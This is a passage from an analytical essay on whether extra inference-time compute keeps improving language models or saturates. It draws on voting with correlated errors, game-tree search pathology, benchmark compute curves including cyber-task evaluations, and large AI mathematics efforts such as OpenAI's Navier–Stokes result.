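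Models that learned from similar text may not err independently. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for voters with a shared cause of error, such as a misleading question. On each question, the shared cause sets the probability that a voter is right, and given that probability, the voters err independently. As voters are added, the majority's error rate converges to the share of questions on which that probability is below one half. Correlation alone only slows the convergence, but on questions that mislead most voters, the majority stays wrong however many vote.

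The effective number of votes therefore doesn't determine how accurate a jury can become. Two imaginary juries show this:

| Chance that each voter is right | Average | ρ | Limit on effective votes | Accuracy of an unlimited jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 75% | 0.12 | 8.3 | 100% |
| 80% on nine tenths of the questions, 30% on the rest | 75% | 0.12 | 8.3 | 90% |

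How well voting works depends on how often most of the voters are misled together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, models from the same company chose the same option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

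Shared mistakes can make a majority vote wrong even when some models answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right label for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding any number of similar models would not raise that above about 2.6.

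The juries in the table show why such a figure isn't enough on its own, but Kohli also measured accuracy directly. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same individual error rates would have scored about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Both this task and a second one, choosing the better of two responses, have only two or three possible answers, so wrong votes can't spread across many different answers.

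Models also fail on the same problems when answers are open-ended. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 MATH-500 problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no method of picking among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and its plausible range is 3% to 8%. Each model gave one answer per problem, so a model might have solved some of the 17 with more attempts.

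Multiple-choice tests can hide this kind of failure, because a large pool of answers usually includes a lucky guess. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 GPQA Diamond questions when the options were shown. When Chen removed the options and a panel of models graded the written answers, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong.

### Varying the attempts

A defender of continued scaling can reply that all these limits hold for a fixed source of answers. A system can change the source by varying its prompts, its sampling temperature (randomness) or the models it uses. This helps if it makes the most common mistake less frequent.

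Suppose, in the opening example, that half the attempts go to a second model that is also right 30% of the time but has a different most common mistake, which it makes 40% of the time. In the combined pool, the right answer stays at 30% while each of the two mistakes drops to 20%, so the vote converges to the right answer. If both models have the same most common mistake, the vote still converges to that mistake. Mixing models can therefore change which answer the vote converges to, but drawing more attempts from the same mixture can't.

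Changing only the prompts or the temperature has improved scores little. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems, using eight attempts per problem by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The standard set-up averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs. Three ways of mixing four different prompts scored 40, 40 and 38, and other temperatures scored between 37 and 40. A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, then 38 and 34 when repeated. Since scores varied by about 1.7 between identical runs, and Nitarach tried most variants only once, the experiment could have missed a gain of a point or two. Higher scores were possible, since the competition's hosts put coverage at about 45.5 after 20 attempts.

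Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling already makes the attempts independent, and the evidence is a negative correlation between attempts on every problem measured. But the formula estimates the success rate from the same N attempts, so the correlation equals −1/(N − 1) whatever the answers were and gives no information about the model. Bay and Yearick's near-zero correlation is better evidence of independence, but a vote also depends on which wrong answers the attempts give, and independent attempts can still tend toward the same one. Bay and Yearick predict that settings that spread the answers out will raise the voting limit. They have published a plan to test this but have not yet run the test.

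Kohli's panel was just as hard to change. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left it worth between 2.15 and 2.17 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered that to 1.94.

Combining answers from different models has worked better than sampling one model repeatedly, at least in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared 32 attempts by one model with a single attempt by each of four models from different developers. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, voting over the 32 attempts scored 43.3% and the four models scored 70.0%. Part of that gap could come from including stronger models. When Liu matched the voters for accuracy, different models still beat repeated attempts by 12.5 to 16.7 points, though on 30 problems that is only four or five more correct answers. On MATH-500, where both methods scored close to the maximum,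 the difference almost disappeared.

The gain also depends on the subject. Liu's four models all gave the same wrong answer on 3% of the GPQA questions, but never on the AIME. These errors came from habits that all four had learned, such as reporting a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use.

Chen found a smaller benefit from mixing models. When three models were about equally good, taking one answer from each beat taking three from the best one by 2.7 points on average. When the models were unequal in quality, voting usually did harm, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Over all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, the vote averaged 10 points below the best model in the trio on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one. Liu also concedes that a vote doesn't beat the strongest model when the models are very unequal, although a user may not know in advance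 which model is strongest.

According to Iyengar, a second model improves coverage only if it does better than the first on the problems that the first still fails after many attempts. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies, but their success rates on individual mathematics problems have a correlation of 0.80, so they mostly struggle with the same problems.

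A second opinion also doesn't clearly help current reasoning models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took a majority vote over 16 answers to each of 150 competition problems, then tried several ways of overruling it. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16, so a better way of counting them could not have helped. Adding a second model improved some of the weaker starting points, but the combination showed no clear advantage over the more accurate model alone, even when that model had only eight attempts. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the answer. Running programs worked better, correcting more answers than it spoiled at every level of agreement tested.

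## The case for saturation: search spaces that grow faster than budgets

If none of the attempts contains the right answer, a better way of choosing among them can't help. Searching over partial solutions might help, because it can drop a bad line of reasoning early and use the compute on a more promising one. But the number of possible solutions multiplies with every extra step, so even an enormous budget may search only a little deeper than a small one.

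### The arithmetic of depth

Beam search limits the work by discarding most of the options at every step. If it scores 16 options each time and keeps the best 4, it generates 320 candidate steps to reach a 20-step solution, however many solutions are possible.

A system that discarded nothing would have to search far more sequences. With ten options at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a billion of nine, so a thousandfold increase in budget extends the search by only three steps. In general, with b options per step, multiplying the budget by m adds log m / log b steps.

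A good prior over moves (an estimate of which steps are likely to be right) lowers b. If the system can ignore all but two of the ten options, the same thousandfold increase allows about ten more steps. But the system may also discard the right step. If the right step is among the top two 95% of the time, the right path survives 20 steps with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, and more searching among the remaining paths cannot raise that. If the right step is among the top three 99% of the time, keeping three raises the figure to 82% but leaves about 3,300 times as many sequences to search.

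The prior matters just as much when a model writes whole solutions without any search. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 8 attempts, but a 200-step solution only about once in 1.4 billion. At 99% per step, it completes the 200-step solution about once in 7 attempts. (These figures are too pessimistic for a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes.)

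A reliable score for unfinished solutions would remove the exponential growth. If the system could check after each step whether the solution was still on track, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would need about 222 single-step attempts to complete the 200-step solution.

### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

Researchers who built game-playing programs met this problem decades ago. Such a program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula, and works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. This procedure is called minimax. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) proved that in an infinite class of games, looking further ahead makes the choice of move increasingly random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. The deeper the search, the more often all the available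 moves get the same score. Before this result, almost everyone had assumed that deeper search gave better moves.

In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) then found the effect in a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares marked 1 or 0 at random. The players take turns cutting it in half and throwing one half away until one square is left. If that square is a 1, the player who moved last wins. The obvious score for a position is the number of 1s still on the board. For comparison, Nau devised a game with the same moves and score, but with the board set up so that a position's strength changes only gradually from move to move.

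The table gives the chance of choosing a winning move over a losing one with 14 moves left. A coin toss would be right half the time.

| Moves searched ahead | Positions scored | Right choice, Pearl's game | Right choice, gradual game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 256 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, scoring two thousand times as many positions reduces a slight advantage to chance. One move deeper, the search is close enough to the end of the game that the count of 1s determines the winner, and the choice of move becomes perfect. Extrapolating from the first four rows would not have predicted this improvement.

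Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, use some simple arithmetic to explain how errors can grow. Suppose that a player has two moves available, and that the score mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, with probability e. The chance of misjudging the player's position by looking one move ahead is then:

- e² if both moves win, because the score has to be wrong about both
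- e(1 − e) if one move wins and the other loses
- 1 − (1 − e)² if both moves lose, because one false win is enough.

For e = 10%, these come to 1%, 9% and 19%. Looking ahead lowers the error in the first two cases but nearly doubles it in the last, because taking the highest score picks up any false win.

Chess programs nevertheless play better when they search deeper. Greater accuracy near the end of the game is not enough to explain this, because the score also becomes much more accurate near the end of Pearl's game, where deeper search still hurts. Nau's explanation is that neighbouring positions in chess tend to be similar, as in the gradual game. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, also reports Pearl's finding that, in one class of games, deeper search helps only if the score's error falls by more than half with every extra move of depth.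 This problem disappears if some lines of play end early, which was Pearl's explanation for chess. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, argues that a realistic model of the errors is enough on its own to explain why deeper search helps, because clearly lost positions are rarely scored as won.

Deeper search hurts more often than researchers once thought. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found that it hurt in 5.5% to 9.2% of chess endgame positions, though it helped overall. In the board game Kalah, it hurt throughout the game if players had enough options per move. It also hurt in 19.7% of positions in a sliding-tile puzzle, which has no opponent.

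The number of options per move also affects whether looking further ahead helps in Pearl's game. Nau found that with five moves left and two options per move, looking three moves ahead instead of one raised the share of right choices from 84% to 89%, but with six options per move, it lowered the share from 68% to 64%. A language model has no opponent, but it has many possible next steps, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring ones can still select bad steps that score well, much as best-of-N does with complete answers.

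### What search has bought in board games

Chess programmers have measured the value of search for longer than programmers in any other field. They use Elo ratings, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. *The New Chess World Champion*, a blog post from about 2015, estimates that doubling a program's speed adds close to 30 points, down from an estimate of 50 a decade earlier. A 50-point lead means scoring about 57% against the slower version, and a 30-point lead means about 54%.

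*Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* supports the same conclusion with a larger test of more than 110,000 games, most of them at small budgets. Each time the program Stockfish doubled the number of positions it examined per move, its playing strength rose by less than the time before, until the gains were almost zero. The smallest gains are also the least certain, because only a few hundred games used the largest budget of 256 million positions.

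Some of that flattening may come from chess itself. Two nearly perfect players will usually draw, and then neither can gain points by playing better. In the forum discussion *Doubling of time control*, Laskos extrapolated that the program Komodo would draw every game against itself at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800, so doubling its thinking time would gain nothing. Laskos later retreated from some of the general claims about ratings in that discussion, but the curve may still bend because such strong players draw so often.

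Better software has reduced the amount of search needed to play chess at a given level. Stockfish needs to examine fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat an opponent of top human strength, according to the same test. IBM's Deep Blue examined at least 200 million per move when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Better scoring and pruning have therefore cut the number of positions needed by a factor of roughly two thousand or more, equivalent to about eleven doublings of speed.

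The gains from search are clearest in Go, where a typical position offers a couple of hundred legal moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, whose neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Its search repeatedly follows a promising line of play, adds a new position at the end, and averages the network's estimate for that position into the values of the moves that led there. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the network's preferred move, a gap that corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search.

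Training can replace much of this search. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the moves that its own search chose, so each round of search started from a better prior. Without search, the final network was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 using search.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training compute trades off against search compute in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much search compute at the same playing strength. Each one-cell increase in the board's width multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Going from an 8-by-8 board to a 9-by-9 board adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's stone, so the number of possible arrangements grows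 by a factor of up to 3^17, or about 129 million. The number of arrangements can therefore grow far faster than the compute budget without putting good play out of reach, as long as a program can learn which ones to ignore.

Much of that learning depends on advantages that games have and most other tasks lack. The rules determine which moves are allowed and where each one leads, and every finished game has a known result, so a program can play millions of games against itself and use the results to correct its score. A model working on a legal argument has no list of allowed moves and may have no reliable way to check its conclusion. The size of the gains doesn't carry over either, because Elo measures strength against opponents, and a steady rise in Elo need not mean a steady rise in the share of problems solved.

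### Search guided by a language model's score

In 2024, Snell and colleagues tested search guided by a learned score, using Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 competition mathematics problems. For each unfinished solution, their scoring model estimated how likely PaLM was to reach the right answer from there. Beam search beat best-of-N with the same scoring model at small budgets, but fell behind as the budget grew toward 256 solutions per problem.

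The effect depended on how hard the problem was for the model. On the easiest two fifths, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N didn't. On the next two fifths, beam search beat best-of-N. On the hardest fifth, no method made meaningful progress. Snell and colleagues suggest that the score is mostly right on easy problems, so searching harder mainly exploits its flaws. On harder problems, the model seldom finds a right answer unaided, and even an imperfect score can steer it toward one.

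Search found some solutions that were padded with repetitive steps and others that were only one or two steps long. Looking ahead before scoring each step didn't solve the problem. It multiplied the compute needed for each step by one plus the number of steps looked ahead, and with equal compute it generally did worse than the other methods. These results come from one older model and one scoring model, and a better scoring model might have kept beam search ahead for longer.

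More recent work measures how much of the failure comes from the score and how much from the search. *P(Yes)* (Stambler, 2026) uses logic puzzles, such as seating guests according to a list of clues. The system fills in a complete answer, asks a model whether all of it is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as a score. It then changes parts of the answer and keeps the highest-scoring version found so far. Qwen3.8-27B had 2 of 128 puzzles completely right before this search and 30 after checking about 217 answers per puzzle.

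The results depended heavily on how the search changed the answers. Changing one entry at a time stalled at 8 puzzles, and doubling the allowed rounds added almost nothing. The seating may improve only if two guests move together, which this method couldn't do. Methods that could change several entries at once kept improving, so the plateau at 8 came from the search method, not the model.

Stambler found a different limit by scoring every possible answer to 51 small puzzles. The highest-scoring answer was right on only 21 (41%), so a search that always finds that answer can do no better on these puzzles, whatever its budget. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the highest-scoring answer was right on 12, so here too the stronger model had the higher limit. On a separate set of 68 short forms, a limited search with the larger model got 34 completely right, while scoring every possible answer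 got 33.

Scoring every possible answer is also feasible only for small puzzles. There are 256 ways to assign four guests to four seats, counting those where guests share a seat, and 16.8 million ways to assign eight guests to eight seats.

### Searching for elliptic curves of high rank

A search can slow down because its targets become too rare, even when every result can be checked perfectly. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate essentially all the others. Mathematicians have long searched for curves of higher rank. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* points out that a claimed record is easy to check, because the finder supplies the curve and enough independent solutions to prove the claim, so false positives are not the obstacle.

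Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 only in 2024. Anthropic's Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, reached 30 on 20 August 2026 and 31 three days later. On 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network, described a curve as the only known example with rank at least 32.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, reported on 19 November that people using AI had searched roughly 10^19 curves. They had found thousands with ranks of at least 30 and 31, but only three of rank at least 32. If curves became rarer by a similar factor over the next two ranks, reaching 34 would take roughly a thousand times as much searching. This estimate is rough because it relies on only three curves and the searches aren't random.

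How people choose which curves to check has mattered as much as how many they check. All the new records rely on a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular geometric surface in a way that tends to produce curves of high rank. The technique serves as a prior over where to look, and that prior is still improving. Since August, Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has found several other surfaces that work similarly well.

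AI has made the search much faster but has not yet changed its basic method. Lewis Combes, one of the finders of a rank-32 curve, told Quanta Magazine that after ranks 30 and 31 a new record every week had seemed possible, as if someone had an unpublished method for producing arbitrarily high ranks. But progress stopped at 32, and Combes sees no sign that anyone has such a method. No one knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so a long wait for a new record could mean either that curves of rank 33 are too rare for the present search to find or that they do not exist.

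## The case for continued scaling: plateaus that move outward

The limits described so far apply to particular models and methods, and a better model or a different method can move them. Each new generation of systems may also level off, but at a larger compute budget and a higher level of performance than the last.

### Noam Brown's argument

In June 2026 Noam Brown argued that current models plateau only at very large compute budgets, that stronger models plateau at even larger ones, and that nobody knows where the ceiling is because measuring it costs too much. In a conference talk the same year, he described an underlying trend in which language models' performance depends more on compute as the models become more capable. A benchmark score measured at a single budget therefore shows only part of what a model can do. Brown wants developers to publish curves of performance against compute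 and to update their safety frameworks to account for people who can afford large budgets.

The case for continued scaling is consistent with individual methods saturating. Noam Brown's slides for Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, give the example of Minerva, an earlier mathematics model. Majority voting raised its score on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 samples. The slides present longer reasoning as an alternative. As the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning, its answers became longer and more accurate. This evidence is only suggestive, because training was changing the model at the same time and may itself have improved accuracy.

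A simple model shows why a stronger agent might keep improving for longer. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of making a mistake it never recovers from in every million tokens of work. The chance that it has avoided such a mistake after 10 million tokens is 0.8^10, or 11%, so most additional tokens would go to runs that have already failed. If a better agent has only a 2% chance of such a mistake per million tokens, its chance of having avoided one is still 82% after 10 million tokens and doesn't fall to 11% until about 110 million, so its plateau comes about eleven times later.

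The claim about the unknown ceiling supports the case less than it first appears to. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the ceiling must be above the last measured score, but perhaps only slightly. To show that plateaus move outward, researchers have to run older and newer models on the same tasks over a wide range of budgets.

### Hacking tasks at 50 million tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran that comparison with Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. AISI published the study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, in March 2026. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a set of hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result). Typical evaluations allow a tenth to a fiftieth as much.

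Larger token budgets seldom changed the results of older models. Many levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors or planned poorly over long stretches. Models released in November 2025 kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little. In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, a log-linear pattern. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

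AISI could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, although older models gained less with the same type of scaffold. AISI did enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. It also noted that results from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

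### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

In June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) extended the work beyond hacking. The study tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The study also included AISI's existing data from two sets of hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

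The set-up was deliberately simple, with a budget of between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When the model's context passed 130,000 tokens, it replaced its earlier work with a summary (context compaction) so that it could continue past the limit of its context window. On the five main benchmarks, it could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each submission, it received the result (whether the answer was right, or its score) in one condition and no feedback in the other. A separate model ended the run if three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. Every model made five runs per task in each condition.

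The table compares average scores at evaluators' usual budget with those at the largest budget tested. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
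| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both rose little beyond the usual budgets. TerminalBench's gain was small because its budget grew by only about a third, but its scores were still climbing at a rate comparable to FrontierMath's. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores barely rose even though the budget almost doubled. The rates for TerminalBench and FrontierMath are both rough estimates. TerminalBench's rate per tenfold increase in budget is extrapolated from a small gain over a short range, and FrontierMath's is based on only 12 problems, with gains that varied widely between models.

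In a July post, *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains in the table are small because evaluators already allow software tasks several million tokens, which is enough for most of this improvement. The 25% also appears to be a relative increase. AISI similarly reports a 22% improvement on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, yet average scores on that benchmark rose by only 11.9 points over a much wider range. With average software scores near 66% at the largest budgets, a relative gain of 25% would be about 13 points.

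The hacking tests provide the clearest cases of success that a small token budget would have missed. In one of them, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to break into a simulated computer network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluation capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, and evaluators could not have told from that result whether a model needed more tokens or could never finish.

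According to AISI, its curves rise smoothly because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so each increase in the token budget brings more tasks within reach. On its shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and the latest models scored even higher with 100 million or more.

### Where the curves went flat

HealthBench is the main counterexample in the same work. It grades replies to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, and all six models levelled off within its usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit, and does little where feedback is weak or absent. A model answering a medical question has no such test to run. McFadyen and colleagues list other possible causes of the plateau, including gaps in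 the models' knowledge, an automatic grader that cannot detect further improvement, and a scaffold that doesn't suit the task.

Nearly every HealthBench run ended because the model had given three equivalent answers in a row, well before it used up the budget, so the flat line doesn't show that models worked through 10 million tokens on a medical question without improving. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs ended this way on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third exhausted the budget. On most of these benchmarks, then, the right-hand end of the curve shows results for models that were allowed more tokens but often stopped before using them. Proponents of saturation can fairly cite this as more evidence that attempts repeat one another, but it leaves open what a scaffold that kept the model trying different approaches would achieve.

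Some room for improvement remained even on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs instead of giving it all to one, the chance of at least one reply above the median score rose from 50% to 78%. The 78% figure measures coverage, without any selection among the replies. Revising within a run also helped. The best submission scored an average of 14 points higher than the first, with most of the improvement coming in the first three submissions. But models often made a good reply worse by continuing to revise it.

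This matters for the other curves too, because McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best submission. A curve drawn this way can never fall, and without feedback the model may be unable to identify which of its answers was right. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a right answer kept it. The conclusions about long runs and parallel runs held under every scoring rule. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

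The condition with feedback amounts to giving the system a perfect verifier, and how much this helps depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. On FrontierMath, the gains with and without feedback were almost the same. Such feedback is realistic for hacking tasks, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but not for exam questions.

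### Do newer models level off later?

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if its slope over the last doubling of the budget is below one point per tenfold increase. This standard is generous, because a curve can count as still improving even if each extra point takes ten times the compute.

By that standard, FrontierMath supports Noam Brown's claim best. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most later ones were still improving at larger budgets. The March hacking results also support it. The evidence from other benchmarks is weaker. Without feedback, all six models except Opus 4.6 flattened on Humanity's Last Exam before 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear order by age, and on HealthBench the plateau didn't move.

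On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, both levelled off within 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 completed few of the steps, while Mythos Preview reached a high average, though not the maximum. The improvement was in the height of the plateau rather than the token budget at which it began. A strong model can even level off sooner than a weaker one because it has less left to solve.

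McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently, though savings in tokens per solved task were uneven. Newer models gained less from splitting a budget into ten separate runs. On FrontierMath, three of them did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. These results limit how far the arguments about resampling apply to newer models.

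### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents for 88 hours

Benchmarks rarely give a model more than a hundred million tokens for one task. In September 2026, OpenAI used about a thousand times that many on a famous open question in mathematics about the equations for fluid motion. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's agents settled the question by proving that a fluid can start smoothly and still develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time.

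A system of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their groups. They sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion output tokens while working on the problem. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check matters because some of the 10,000 agents would surely produce convincing but wrong proofs over days of work.

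If 10,000 agents wrote all 130 billion tokens, each wrote an average of 13 million. That is within the range AISI allows a single agent on one benchmark task, so the run was exceptional mainly for how many agents worked together. The run shows that at least one system could do something useful with more than a hundred billion tokens.

OpenAI's result is much weaker evidence about the shape of a scaling curve, because OpenAI ran the full effort once and tried no smaller budgets. A single success is consistent with either a 10% or a 99% chance of solving the problem at that budget, and the chance could already have been close to 99% with a hundredth of the agents.

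OpenAI also changed the system during the run, switching the agents to a version of the model with more training when it became available. Staff steered the work too, at first by giving some groups versions of the problem aimed at proving that fluids stay smooth and others versions aimed at disproving it. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI responded by moving agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and giving them the Euler solution. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

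The Euler result is the nearest thing to a run with a smaller budget. It took at most about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. But the problems are different, and the Navier–Stokes effort started from the Euler solution, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed.

The unsuccessful attempts are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems, and about 170 billion of those went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, including the other open Millennium problems. OpenAI announced no solutions to those problems at the time, but this isn't evidence that the agents had reached a plateau, because OpenAI took agents off them once Navier–Stokes looked more promising.

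### Hundreds of results at three hours each

A month later OpenAI released a much larger set of mathematical results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, each dealing with one open problem. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used compute equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful consumer service.

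Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that three hours of Pro thinking uses 1 million to 20 million tokens. On that estimate, Navier–Stokes would have taken at least 6,500 times as many tokens as a typical result in the October release. They also report OpenAI's count, in which the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. By that count, it made progress on about 9% of all the problems it received and fully solved about 6%. OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of the results. It had withdrawn three proofs within days, so there were some false positives, but too few to undermine the release.

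These results support continued scaling in one respect, since a few hours of work by one agent still uses far more compute than a chatbot's usual reply. But they also show, within a month of the Navier–Stokes result, that a model can produce major results without a swarm of 10,000 agents.

The three-hour average covers only the problems the model solved, which probably needed the least compute. With a larger budget, the model might have solved many of the other 3,600 or so, or almost none. OpenAI could find out by giving a random sample of the failures ten times as much compute and counting the new solutions. One result suggests that the hardest problems take more compute. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. OpenAI said that this proof didn't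 come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

### More compute or a better model?

Both releases came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI began working on the Millennium problems partly because the model had done so much better than earlier models on the company's benchmarks. A better model, rather than more inference-time compute, could therefore explain all the results in the two releases.

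An earlier set of results shows how hard it is to separate the two. In August 2026 an internal version of Astra solved ten problems whose main results, according to OpenAI, had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on and failed to solve. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems. It also reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said the publicly available Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access.

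Ryan Fedasiuk, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable had both proved one of the ten results, the existence of "nonsofic" groups in algebra, in their ordinary chat interfaces. So existing models could already solve at least some of the problems, but nobody had run them on those problems for long enough. The comparison makes the older models look somewhat better than they are, because people knew by then which problems an AI could solve and no longer had to use compute on the far larger number it couldn't.

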